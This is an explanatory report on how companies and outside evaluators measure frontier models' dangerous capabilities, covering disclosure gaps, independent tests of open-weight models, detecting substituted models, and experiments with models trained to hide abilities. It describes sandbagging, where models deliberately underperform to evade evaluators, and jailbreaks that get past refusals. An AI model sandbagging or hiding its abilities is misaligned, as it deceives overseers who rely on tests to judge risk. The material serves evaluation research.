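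*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a broader survey, is less informative about capability than its headline scores make it appear. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each. Some of the fall is probably due to changes in method, since the team had rewritten the indicators and added new companies. But some companies also stopped disclosing information. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power used in training, but in 2025 it did not.

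Many of the indicators cover things like energy use and the treatment of data workers, so a company could score well on those and still disclose little about what its model can do. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published evaluation results but explained their methods poorly. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a score comes from memorization.

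For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 AI agents, which are products that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. They found no public information for 198 of 1,350 fields, or about 15%. Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute, because tools and the software around a model (its harness) can greatly change what it achieves.

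### Results with and without safeguards

Safeguards can hide a model's dangerous abilities, so outsiders need results from tests both with and without them to know what the model can do and whether the safeguards work. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found that most companies reported only one kind of test. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without defining the term, and gave no results with safeguards. Google gave results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of its R1 model.

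Their small experiment shows why a reader needs both numbers. They had no versions of the models without safeguards, so they measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough to get past the filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
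|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally worrying if we consider only what they know. If we consider only compliance, o1 looks similar to Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though o1 knows much more and would be more dangerous if someone stole its weights. The models are old and the test was only a demonstration, but the same comparison applies to newer models.

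Developers have since moved towards what Bowen and colleagues wanted. By 2026, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had reported some tests on versions of their models with refusals removed or reduced. Meta concluded that Muse Spark without safeguards met its "high risk" threshold for chemistry and biology, and that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". The Future of Life Institute's tables list no such version among Google's methods for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

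### From a score to a claim of safety

Even if a report gives all the scores and settings, a reader still has to know why the company thinks those scores are low enough. Stein-Perlman (2025) argues in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic largely omitted this reasoning.

OpenAI, for example, wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, but could not yet do so. It published o3's results on four biology tests. The model did so well on the first that OpenAI said the test was close to its ceiling, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. Stein-Perlman thinks these results suggest that o3 did have dangerous abilities, or at least don't rule them out. OpenAI didn't explain why it concluded otherwise.

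Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 fell below its threshold for concern about biological weapons, but did not make clear which tests determined this. In cybersecurity, it reported that Opus 4 did "generally" better than an earlier model on three simulated networks, two of which the earlier model had already succeeded on.

Stein-Perlman also found signs of weak elicitation. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a score of 0.24 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, while METR had got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic said the scores weren't directly comparable, but didn't explain the difference. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, and later about 0.72, after recalculating the score to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman calls his examples cherry-picked, because outsiders can't see enough for a systematic analysis. The examples show that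 large underestimates happened, but not how common they were.

One reader replied that very high thresholds could be reasonable, because tests don't require the long memory and continual learning that real work does. A model might beat experts on a quiz and still be of little use in a laboratory. This may be right, and if so, it would justify OpenAI's conclusion about o3. But OpenAI could have made this argument in its report, where biologists could have disputed it.

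Companies now explain more of their reasoning. OpenAI said it placed GPT-5.5 below its highest level of cyber risk because the model couldn't, by itself, produce complete working attacks on well-defended real targets. Outsiders can dispute that claim, and could refute it by demonstrating such an attack.

Other decisions rest on evidence that readers can't check. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.7 could not automate the company's research. It based this conclusion partly on the trend in its models' measured capabilities and partly on the judgement of the officer in charge of its safety policy, who had talked to staff and watched their work. Anthropic also published scores on research tasks but did not use them for the decision, so an outsider who reproduced them would learn little about whether the decision was correct.

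### Late and missing reports

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a model card, explaining that the release was experimental. It published a short card in April, which had grown to 17 pages by the time of the Future of Life Institute's July survey. At that stage, Google still described the release as a "Preview" and promised a detailed technical report once the model family was generally available. The report that Reed and colleagues scored came out on 27 June. People could use the model, or try to misuse it, before the full release, though the distinction between a preview and a full release may matter inside Google.

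xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a card. When critics complained that the company had not tested for dangerous capabilities, Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, answered that it had. xAI had not published the results. The card that the Future of Life Institute cites in its November tables has a file name dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. It reports tests in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and deception, but none in AI research.

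DeepSeek's V4 is the clearest case from 2026. When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, it had found no mention of tests for any of the five kinds of danger it was checking. DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's questionnaire, so it gave the institute no explanation. According to the institute's survey, no binding national rule or standard in China deals explicitly with the extreme risks of advanced models, and Chinese companies make fewer voluntary safety commitments than American ones, perhaps partly because they expect the government to set the requirements. Conditions in China can't be the whole explanation, since the French company Mistral published no more about its Large 3 model.

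### Choosing which results to publish

A company that publishes results can pick its best ones. The best-documented case is from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before it released Llama 4. Companies could choose which variant's score to make public.

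Picking the best of 27 variants raises the score even if they are all equally good. If random error follows a normal distribution, the highest of 27 scores will on average be about two standard deviations above the true value. With a standard deviation of 10 points, that is about 20 points.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the paper's conclusions. It replied that any developer could submit models for private testing, and that the site wasn't treating others unfairly just because one company chose to submit more. It also saw no sense in listing scores for models that the public couldn't use. The last point has some merit, and votes cast after a release will gradually correct a score that was too high by luck. But a reader who sees one score and doesn't know about the other 26 can't adjust for that luck.

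In commercial rankings, companies select results that make a model look stronger. With dangerous capabilities, the temptation is to make it look weaker, though there is much less evidence of companies doing this. In one example from Stein-Perlman, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had done so well on a set of biology questions that the company no longer considered the test a valid way to rule out danger. Anthropic used the test again in its report on Claude 4, and said only that the models were below the threshold. It didn't explain why it had gone back to the test, though it may have had a good reason.

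### Reasons for leaving things out

Leaving some details out of a report protects the public. A full set of questions about weaponising a virus could help an attacker, as could the prompts that got the best answers from a model. Publishing a test can also ruin it, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models. Elicitation methods also have commercial value, since much the same techniques get good work out of a model for paying customers.

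Reed and colleagues accept these reasons but think they justify less secrecy than companies practise. A developer could publish one sample question with the name of the pathogen blacked out, as OpenAI did in an earlier study. It could also show its full elicitation methods to an independent reviewer, who would publicly vouch for them. STREAM gives credit for this arrangement when a company withholds details for security reasons.

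Many of the details that companies leave out would reveal no hazardous information or trade secrets, such as the number of questions in a test or the average score of human experts. Companies could often copy these from the paper that introduced the benchmark. Some of the omissions may be due to rushed work, since companies sometimes test models under severe time pressure before a release.

Companies find it harder to state the conditions that would change their minds. A company that weighs many kinds of evidence may not be able to name in advance the score that would change its conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that it instead publish an indicative set of results, which it could revise later. Stein-Perlman, by contrast, thinks that explaining how to interpret the results "should be easy".

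Incentives probably matter as much as any of these reasons. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose far more and stay in business, but it is weaker evidence about the leading developers, since IBM sells mainly to other businesses and has less to lose by revealing how it builds its models.

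### Tests that nobody has reported

A survey of published documents can't settle whether a company ran a test that it didn't report. In late July 2025, for example, such a survey would have found no tests of Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI's own adviser said that the company had run them. The Future of Life Institute wrote "None" in the empty cells of its July 2025 table, then changed this to the more accurate "Not Mentioned" in later editions.

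Five of the nine companies in the 2026 survey returned the questionnaire. They included Z.ai but not the other three companies that had published no details of biological or chemical tests. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or merely discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

Developers also publish some evidence outside the safety sections of their reports. Z.ai's technical report on GLM-5 gives a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. Z.ai presented the score as an achievement, and the institute noted that it was unrelated to any risk assessment. The company had evidently tested an ability that attackers could use, but readers can't tell from the report whether it had also considered the danger. There is even less evidence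 for DeepSeek's V4, and the institute's table would look the same if DeepSeek had run every test in Anthropic's system card without publishing the results.

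## Tests of released models without the developer's help

DeepSeek published no tests of V4 for dangerous capabilities, but it did publish the model's weights, so anyone with enough computing power could run such tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and found V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had assessed. On CAISI's combined measure, it was about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. (CAISI has since changed its name, and its web page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.)

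Outsiders can therefore learn a lot about a model even if its developer tells them nothing. Most of the detailed examples concern open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain.

### METR's tests of DeepSeek and Qwen

METR's *Evaluation reports* lists 13 evaluations between March 2023 and November 2025. METR did ten in partnership with developers and three with no company involvement. Those three covered DeepSeek's V3, DeepSeek's R1, and a later group of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family.

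METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) tested R1 on 76 tasks, mainly in hacking, AI research and software engineering, that take a skilled person between five minutes and eight hours. R1 worked through a command line. At each step, METR's software had the model write a plan, propose six commands and score each one twice, then ran the command with the best average score. Each run could last up to ten hours and use up to 8 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

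METR then fitted a curve showing how R1's success rate fell as tasks took people longer. The curve crossed 50% at about 35 minutes, which is R1's time horizon. That was slightly longer than the time horizon of o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September 2024, and much shorter than that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At an 80% success rate, none of the models METR compared could handle tasks longer than 20 minutes.

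The older V3 had a horizon of about 33 minutes, so R1 had gained only two minutes. In DeepSeek's own paper, R1 beat V3 by 30 and 38 percentage points on two tests of short programming problems, but by much less on two others. The two large gains alone would have suggested a far more capable agent than METR found. METR's result suggests that R1's skill at short problems didn't carry over to longer work with tools, at least in METR's harness.

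R1 did worse on the AI research tasks in RE-Bench. With 16 hours per task, it matched a human expert at the 28th percentile and roughly equalled what o1 achieved in one hour. METR concluded that R1 probably couldn't speed up AI research much.

METR deliberately made its tasks easier than real cybercrime or real AI research, and argued that failing them was a good sign that a model lacked dangerous autonomous abilities. This approach is sensible, but how much reassurance a failure gives depends on elicitation, which METR described as only moderate. R1 improved noticeably on METR's practice tasks after less than a week of work on the harness. It also had faults that further training might fix, such as inventing the output of a tool it hadn't used. METR didn't do that training, and it didn't check whether R1 was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Someone with the weights and more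 time could well get R1 past 35 minutes.

METR published the third report in June 2025 and called it preliminary. According to a passage quoted by the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models had about the same autonomous capabilities as the best models of late 2024.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, as CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* describes. It concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost and security. One test measured the models' willingness to answer harmful requests rather than their ability. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models,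 according to CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2025).

The 94% figure means that refusals would seldom hinder a tester measuring what the DeepSeek model can do, though it doesn't measure how useful the answers were. The same tester, using an ordinary account, would find it harder to get an American model to perform near the limit of its abilities.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its method in more detail. The report is dated three weeks after Z.ai released the model in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that neither the compression nor a setup mistake was lowering the model's performance.

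CAISI had no private help from Z.ai, but it used the developer's published recommended settings and, for mathematics, a prompt from the model's download page. Without that prompt, the mathematics scores were 5–10% lower. A developer that publishes weights without good instructions, intentionally or not, makes its model look weaker.

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's results on two software benchmarks contradict this:

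| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |

On the public benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored four points behind Opus 4.6, an older model than the two Z.ai had named. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, it scored 18 points behind. The public problems, or similar ones, may have been in GLM-5.2's training data. PortBench also tests a different skill, rewriting a program in another language, so contamination may not fully explain the larger gap. Either way, CAISI could dispute Z.ai's claim without access to Z.ai's records.

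To compare models overall, CAISI borrows a method from school testing. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. GLM-5.2's ability came out close to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. In cybersecurity, which CAISI fitted separately, it was close to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. A single number makes models easy to compare, but it can hide an unusual strength in one narrow skill, which is often what evaluators of dangerous capabilities are looking for.

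CAISI tested the American models (Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview) with their outer filters switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. An outsider with only public accounts could have measured GLM-5.2 just as well, but would probably have underestimated the American models and therefore their lead over GLM-5.2.

### Four to seven months behind

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. AISI's internal tests had shown a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

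The estimate comes from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems that need a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

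The other is a simulated company network of about 20 computers called The Last Ones. To take it over, an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Models had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell from this whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of what it was doing in a long task.

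"Four to seven months" is the range of results across different tests, not a margin of error, and it describes GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. V4-Pro therefore trailed those models by more than seven months on that test.

Measuring a lag between models avoids some of the trouble with elicitation, because a harness that holds every model back equally doesn't change their order. The comparison is still skewed if the harness suits some models better than others. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and said it had probably underestimated them slightly.

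The figure also goes out of date quickly. In November 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported estimates that the general gap between Chinese and Western models could widen to nine months, partly because Chinese companies were having trouble getting chips.

### One success in ten

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the British and American institutes published a joint assessment a week later, before the weights were due to be released. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. Their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability is based on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models.

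*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. But K3 finished all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had a way in, a capability that its average doesn't show.

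One success in ten runs shows that K3 can do it, but the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the institutes had stopped after five runs, they would have had an even chance of missing the success.

The most serious kind of result in ExploitBench is running code of the model's own choosing on the target. K3 never did this, while the leading models did it on about 20 of the 41 tasks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a report by the private evaluator Irregular, found much the same pattern. K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 at long attacks but solved nothing in Irregular's hardest set. Two sets of tests that agree are better evidence than one, although both could have left the same method untried.

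Even with a model's weights, outsiders can't always measure how a training choice changed its abilities. Moonshot said it had removed hacking material from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which then scored 81.0% on an internal test, against 90.5% for a similar version trained without that precaution. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* noted that nobody had independently verified the figures. Once Moonshot publishes the weights, outsiders can test K3.1 Pro's hacking for themselves, but they would also need the other version to measure how much the precaution reduced it.

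### Two scores for one model

In September 2026 ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs reasoning benchmarks, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same day for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information available to the model during a long session.

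The higher score shows that Astra can complete almost all of the benchmark with the right software. An outsider who had only the standard harness would have reported 62.7% in good faith, far below what Astra can score. The standard score is still better for comparing Astra with other models, since a rival might also improve a lot with software built for it. Neither score shows how much of the performance comes from the weights and how much from the software, or whether OpenAI's features would help Astra as much on other tasks.

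A difference in budget can have a similar effect. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested AI on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The run with a fixed budget solved two of them, and all attempts together reportedly solved five. If the five solutions are correct, the fixed-budget run missed three problems that AI could solve. But five isn't a success rate, and a reader would need to know how many attempts there were and what they cost to judge how easily someone could repeat the result. The fixed-budget result is fairer for comparison with another model given the same budget, but it doesn't show that the other problems were too hard.

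Repeated runs can also reveal differences between models that score the same per run. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test in which A Security, an Israeli company, had seven models search purpose-built websites for 14 planted flaws, three times each. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both found 86% of the flaws per run. Across the three runs combined, GLM 5.3 found every flaw and Gemini found no more than 93%, so an attacker who could run a model three times would prefer GLM.

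DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest per run, at 93%, ahead of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The government tests, which had put closed models ahead, used different models and software. A Security ran its test inside its own four-agent hacking product and included no Anthropic model, so its result doesn't overturn theirs. But it shows that someone with a particular tool may get more from an open-weight model than a general ranking suggests.

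Changing the test method sometimes changes models' scores without changing how the models compare. A commenter on *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that CAISI and ARC Prize had got different results on an earlier puzzle benchmark, ARC-AGI-2. CAISI gave GPT-5.5 79% and Opus 4.6 63%, while ARC Prize gave them 85% and about 69%. ARC Prize's scores were about six points higher, but GPT-5.5 led by about 16 points in both tests. AISI also found that the open-weight models it tested still matched the same closed models when it raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks.

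The same token limit can cost very different amounts with different models, though. AISI estimated that a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 full runs with V4-Pro.

### Refusals, limits and late results

Counting refusals as failures can greatly lower a model's score. Suppose a model refuses 30% of the tasks and solves half of the rest. It scores 35%, but if it could have solved every task it refused, its true score would be 65%. Scoring only the tasks it attempted gives 50%, but this can also be wrong, because the refused tasks may be harder or easier than the others.

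Testers can sometimes get round refusals without the developer's help. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, mainly those that involved working out how a program functions from its compiled code, but AISI got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times. Jailbreaks are less reliable for measuring ability. CAISI found that they often made GLM-5.2's answers to malicious questions less detailed, so a tester who used one might have got past the refusal and still underestimated what the model could do.

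Rate limits, which cap how much an account can send in a given time, slow down long tests. Ten full runs of The Last Ones can use a billion tokens, which would take about a week at a limit of 100,000 tokens a minute. The company may also notice a week of hacking requests and block the account.

Running open weights avoids those limits but takes a lot of hardware. MeriTalk's *NIST seeks industry to host AI models for national security reviews* reports that CAISI has asked private companies whether they could host open-weight models for its evaluations. METR tested R1 through another company's servers and left out about 3% of the runs because the servers were unstable. Leaving them out made little difference if they were like the rest, but excluding crashed runs can make a model look more capable than it is, since careless work by the model can cause a crash.

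Few organisations can do this work, and they can't test everything. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements may come some time after a model's release, or not at all. The product may change in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as companies adjust the model and the software around it. They recommend that evaluators state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions change. Without a record of those conditions, a tester who gets a different score in March than in January can't easily tell whether the model changed or the difference is noise.

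### Finding out which model is answering

Customers usually can't see which model answers them. A company that hosts someone else's model can save money by running a compressed version, or a different, cheaper model, under the same name, and its customers will then be testing the wrong model. A Security had a related problem with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. One provider kept falling back from the requested route, so A Security had to fix the route and run the model through another provider.

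A tester can detect that a service has substituted a different model by comparing many answers to the same question. One answer is rarely enough, because a model can answer differently each time. Suppose a tester asks a model 100 times to name a random number and gets "seven" 60 times, then repeats the test on a service advertised as offering the same model and gets "seven" 40 times. If the two models were the same, a difference that large would occur only about once in 200 comparisons.

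*Model Equality Testing* (2024) extended this idea to whole passages of text. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a known genuine copy of the model, then measures how much the two sets of answers differ. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the tester can pool the answers, split them at random many times, and count how often the random halves differ as much as the real sets. With about ten answers per prompt, the best of the simple tests caught the typical alteration 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, the method flagged 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, when one or two false alarms would be expected at the usual 5% error rate. The researchers also released a million answers from five models, including compressed versions and versions with watermarks, hidden patterns that mark text as machine-made.

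A later audit, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. It mainly used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that tries to identify a model from its answers. As a second check, it applied the 2024 test to three of the services, covering eight combinations of service and model on four benchmarks. The two methods broadly agreed. For example, one service's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" both differed from OpenAI's official versions on mathematics and science questions, and LLMmap also flagged both as unusual.

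These tests detect differences in a model's answers, which don't necessarily mean that the model has lost ability. A hidden system prompt or a harmless change in settings could change the answers without making the model worse at hacking. *Real Money, Fake Models* points out that passing doesn't prove a service is honest either, since the test covers only the answers the tester collected. A service could use the expected model for those prompts and a different one for others.

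The method also needs a genuine copy of the model for comparison. Testers can run their own copy if the weights are open, but the official service is the only reference for a closed model. They can therefore catch a dishonest reseller but have nothing to check the developer against. At best, they can save the developer's answers and compare them with later ones. This can show that the service has changed, but not whether it was offering the full model when the first answers were saved.

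### What months of public use can show

Millions of people use the leading models, and they try far more things than any evaluator could. If none of them has reported that a model can do something, that is some evidence that it can't. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people tried, how often they would have succeeded if the model could do it, and how likely a success was to become public.

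Suppose 10,000 people try to get a model to do something and, if it has the ability, 1% of them succeed, which is about 100 successes. If only one success in a hundred becomes public, we would expect one report, and there would be a 37% chance of seeing none. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model had the ability should lower that only to 27% after seeing no reports. If half the successes became public, we would expect 50 reports, and seeing none would be very strong evidence that the model lacks the ability.

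Months without reports of a capability are therefore strong evidence that a model lacks it, if success is easy to recognise and people want to tell others about it. If a released model could reliably solve famous open problems in mathematics, mathematicians would publish the proofs. Many ordinary coding skills would also be noticed, because thousands of companies test them every day in the hope of saving money.

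A lack of public reports is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if people would use that ability in secret. A criminal who gets a model to break into company networks has good reason not to mention it, and the victims may never learn how the attack worked. Someone who got useful help with a pathogen would be even less likely to say so, and might need a laboratory to find out whether the advice was right.

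With a closed model, filters may also have stopped nearly everyone who tried to misuse it. Those failed attempts would be evidence that the filters work, but not much evidence of what the model could do for someone who got past them. Open-weight models don't have this protection, so a lack of reported misuse is somewhat more informative for them, provided that people have really tried. Popularity alone doesn't show that they have. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but most of those users presumably never tried to hack anything.

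Even a very large number of attempts can miss an ability if they all use the same method. Most people type a request into a chat window and try again a few times if the answer is bad. Very few build a harness and let a model work on a simulated network for 100 million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo was already on sale to the public when the Naptime harness got much better results from it on software flaws.

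## Experiments with models whose abilities were hidden on purpose

Nobody knows the best score a real model could get. To measure how much a test misses, researchers therefore take a model with a known ability, suppress that ability, and see how much of it testers can recover.

Suppose a model scores H with the ability available, L with it suppressed, and E after the testers have done their best. The share they recovered is

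R = (E − L) / (H − L)

If a model normally scores 70%, researchers might suppress the ability so that it scores 30%. Testers who then raise the score to 40% have recovered a quarter of the hidden ability.

Most of these experiments imitate sandbagging, which a model might do by itself or because someone trained or instructed it to underperform.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, they performed like a much weaker model. The hidden abilities were writing code, solving competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers then tried to recover each ability without the password.

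Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, often recovered most of the hidden performance from one correct example when a task called for a long answer, and 512 examples did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. The right option out of four carries at most two bits of information, so a model learns much less from it than from a worked solution.

The examples had to be good, though. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models often stayed well short of their full ability, no matter how many examples they saw. The researchers think this result weakens the conclusions one can draw from tests like Anthropic's, which tried to bring out Claude 3's abilities in cybersecurity and weapons-related science by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude.

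An evaluator who can't write a correct answer may still recognise one. Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked models attempt 640 problems, trained them on the best 64 attempts, and repeated this 50 times. The training recovered most of the models' ability to write code and explain mistakes. It worked less well on mathematics, where the locked models produced too few correct answers to learn from. If a model solves one problem in 10,000, a round of 640 attempts has a 94% chance of containing no correct answer.

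### Searching with prompts and transcripts

Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make their models resist clever prompts, so their results provide little evidence about how well prompting reveals hidden abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test that AISI ran with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test. It also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages, to see whether these would cause false alarms. A second team of three or four people had to identify the models that sandbagged.

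The searchers first had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. At the end of each stage, they gave a probability that each model was sandbagging. A verdict counted as correct if this probability was at least 90% for a sandbagger or no more than 50% for an honest model.

| Model | Truth | Probability given before training access | Probability given after training access |
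|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on a hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The searchers got one model right in the first stage and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. After the first stage, they were confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. The scoring rules probably led them to exaggerate their probabilities, but they were still wrong to trust Cedar.

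The team relied heavily on prompts, including worked examples and sixteen other sets of opening instructions, some of which, such as Bible verses, should have had no effect. Cedar improved less than some honest models. The team correctly became suspicious of Oak when prompting raised its hacking score by 8 percentage points, but prompting raised honest models' scores too.

Yew caused a false alarm. It was a copy of the weak model that the searchers were using as their honest reference, altered to look larger. The searchers expected a larger model to do better, so they mistook its ordinary failures for deliberate ones.

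The same methods had worked better in an easier practice game. The team exposed one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, found some reason to suspect the other by prompting it, and accused none of the three honest models. So an outsider with ordinary access may catch clumsy underperformance, such as an absurd mistake in a simple sum, but can't count on catching a model whose mistakes look like a weaker model's.

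Evaluators can detect some sandbagging by analyzing a model's answers statistically. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested two checks on models instructed to underperform. One looks for an unlikely pattern of right and wrong answers, such as missing easy questions and getting hard ones right. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it caught 90% of the runs in which a model failed on chosen questions and 97% of those in which it failed in response to a cue, but only 35% of those in which it underperformed evenly.

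The other check uses 40 questions to compare a model's ability with its own earlier score. It caught 84% of the even kind, and the two checks together caught 94–97% of all runs. But an outsider testing a new model has no earlier score, although the model's developer may have one. Cedar would also be harder to catch, because it had learned to copy the mistakes of a real weaker model, and these might form a normal pattern.

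Even a test that catches most sandbagging models can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 in 20 models sandbags, and a test catches 95% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of honest models. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag about 48 sandbaggers and 95 honest models, so about two in three alarms would be false.

### Training on a few examples

Being able to train Cedar changed the searchers' view of it. For each test they tried, they trained it repeatedly on one correct solution written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4. Cedar's scores rose above those it reached with its password. The searchers ran out of time to do the same with Oak on the hacking test, but when Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

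Oak's password had raised its score by only 13 points. By the formula above, the training recovered about 270% of the hidden ability, so it did more than undo the sandbagging. Training on one example also raised honest Baobab's score on a set of difficult science questions by 10 points. On a noughts-and-crosses test, most models reached nearly 100% after training, because the opponent always played the same way and the models only had to repeat the winning moves.

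These extra gains make it hard to prove that a model was sandbagging. They matter less to someone who only wants to know what the model can do, since anyone who can train the model can easily bring out an ability that takes only one example. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the tasks in a test to remove any sandbagging, without waiting for proof of it. The noughts-and-crosses result shows, however, that a higher score after training doesn't always mean the model has a general ability.

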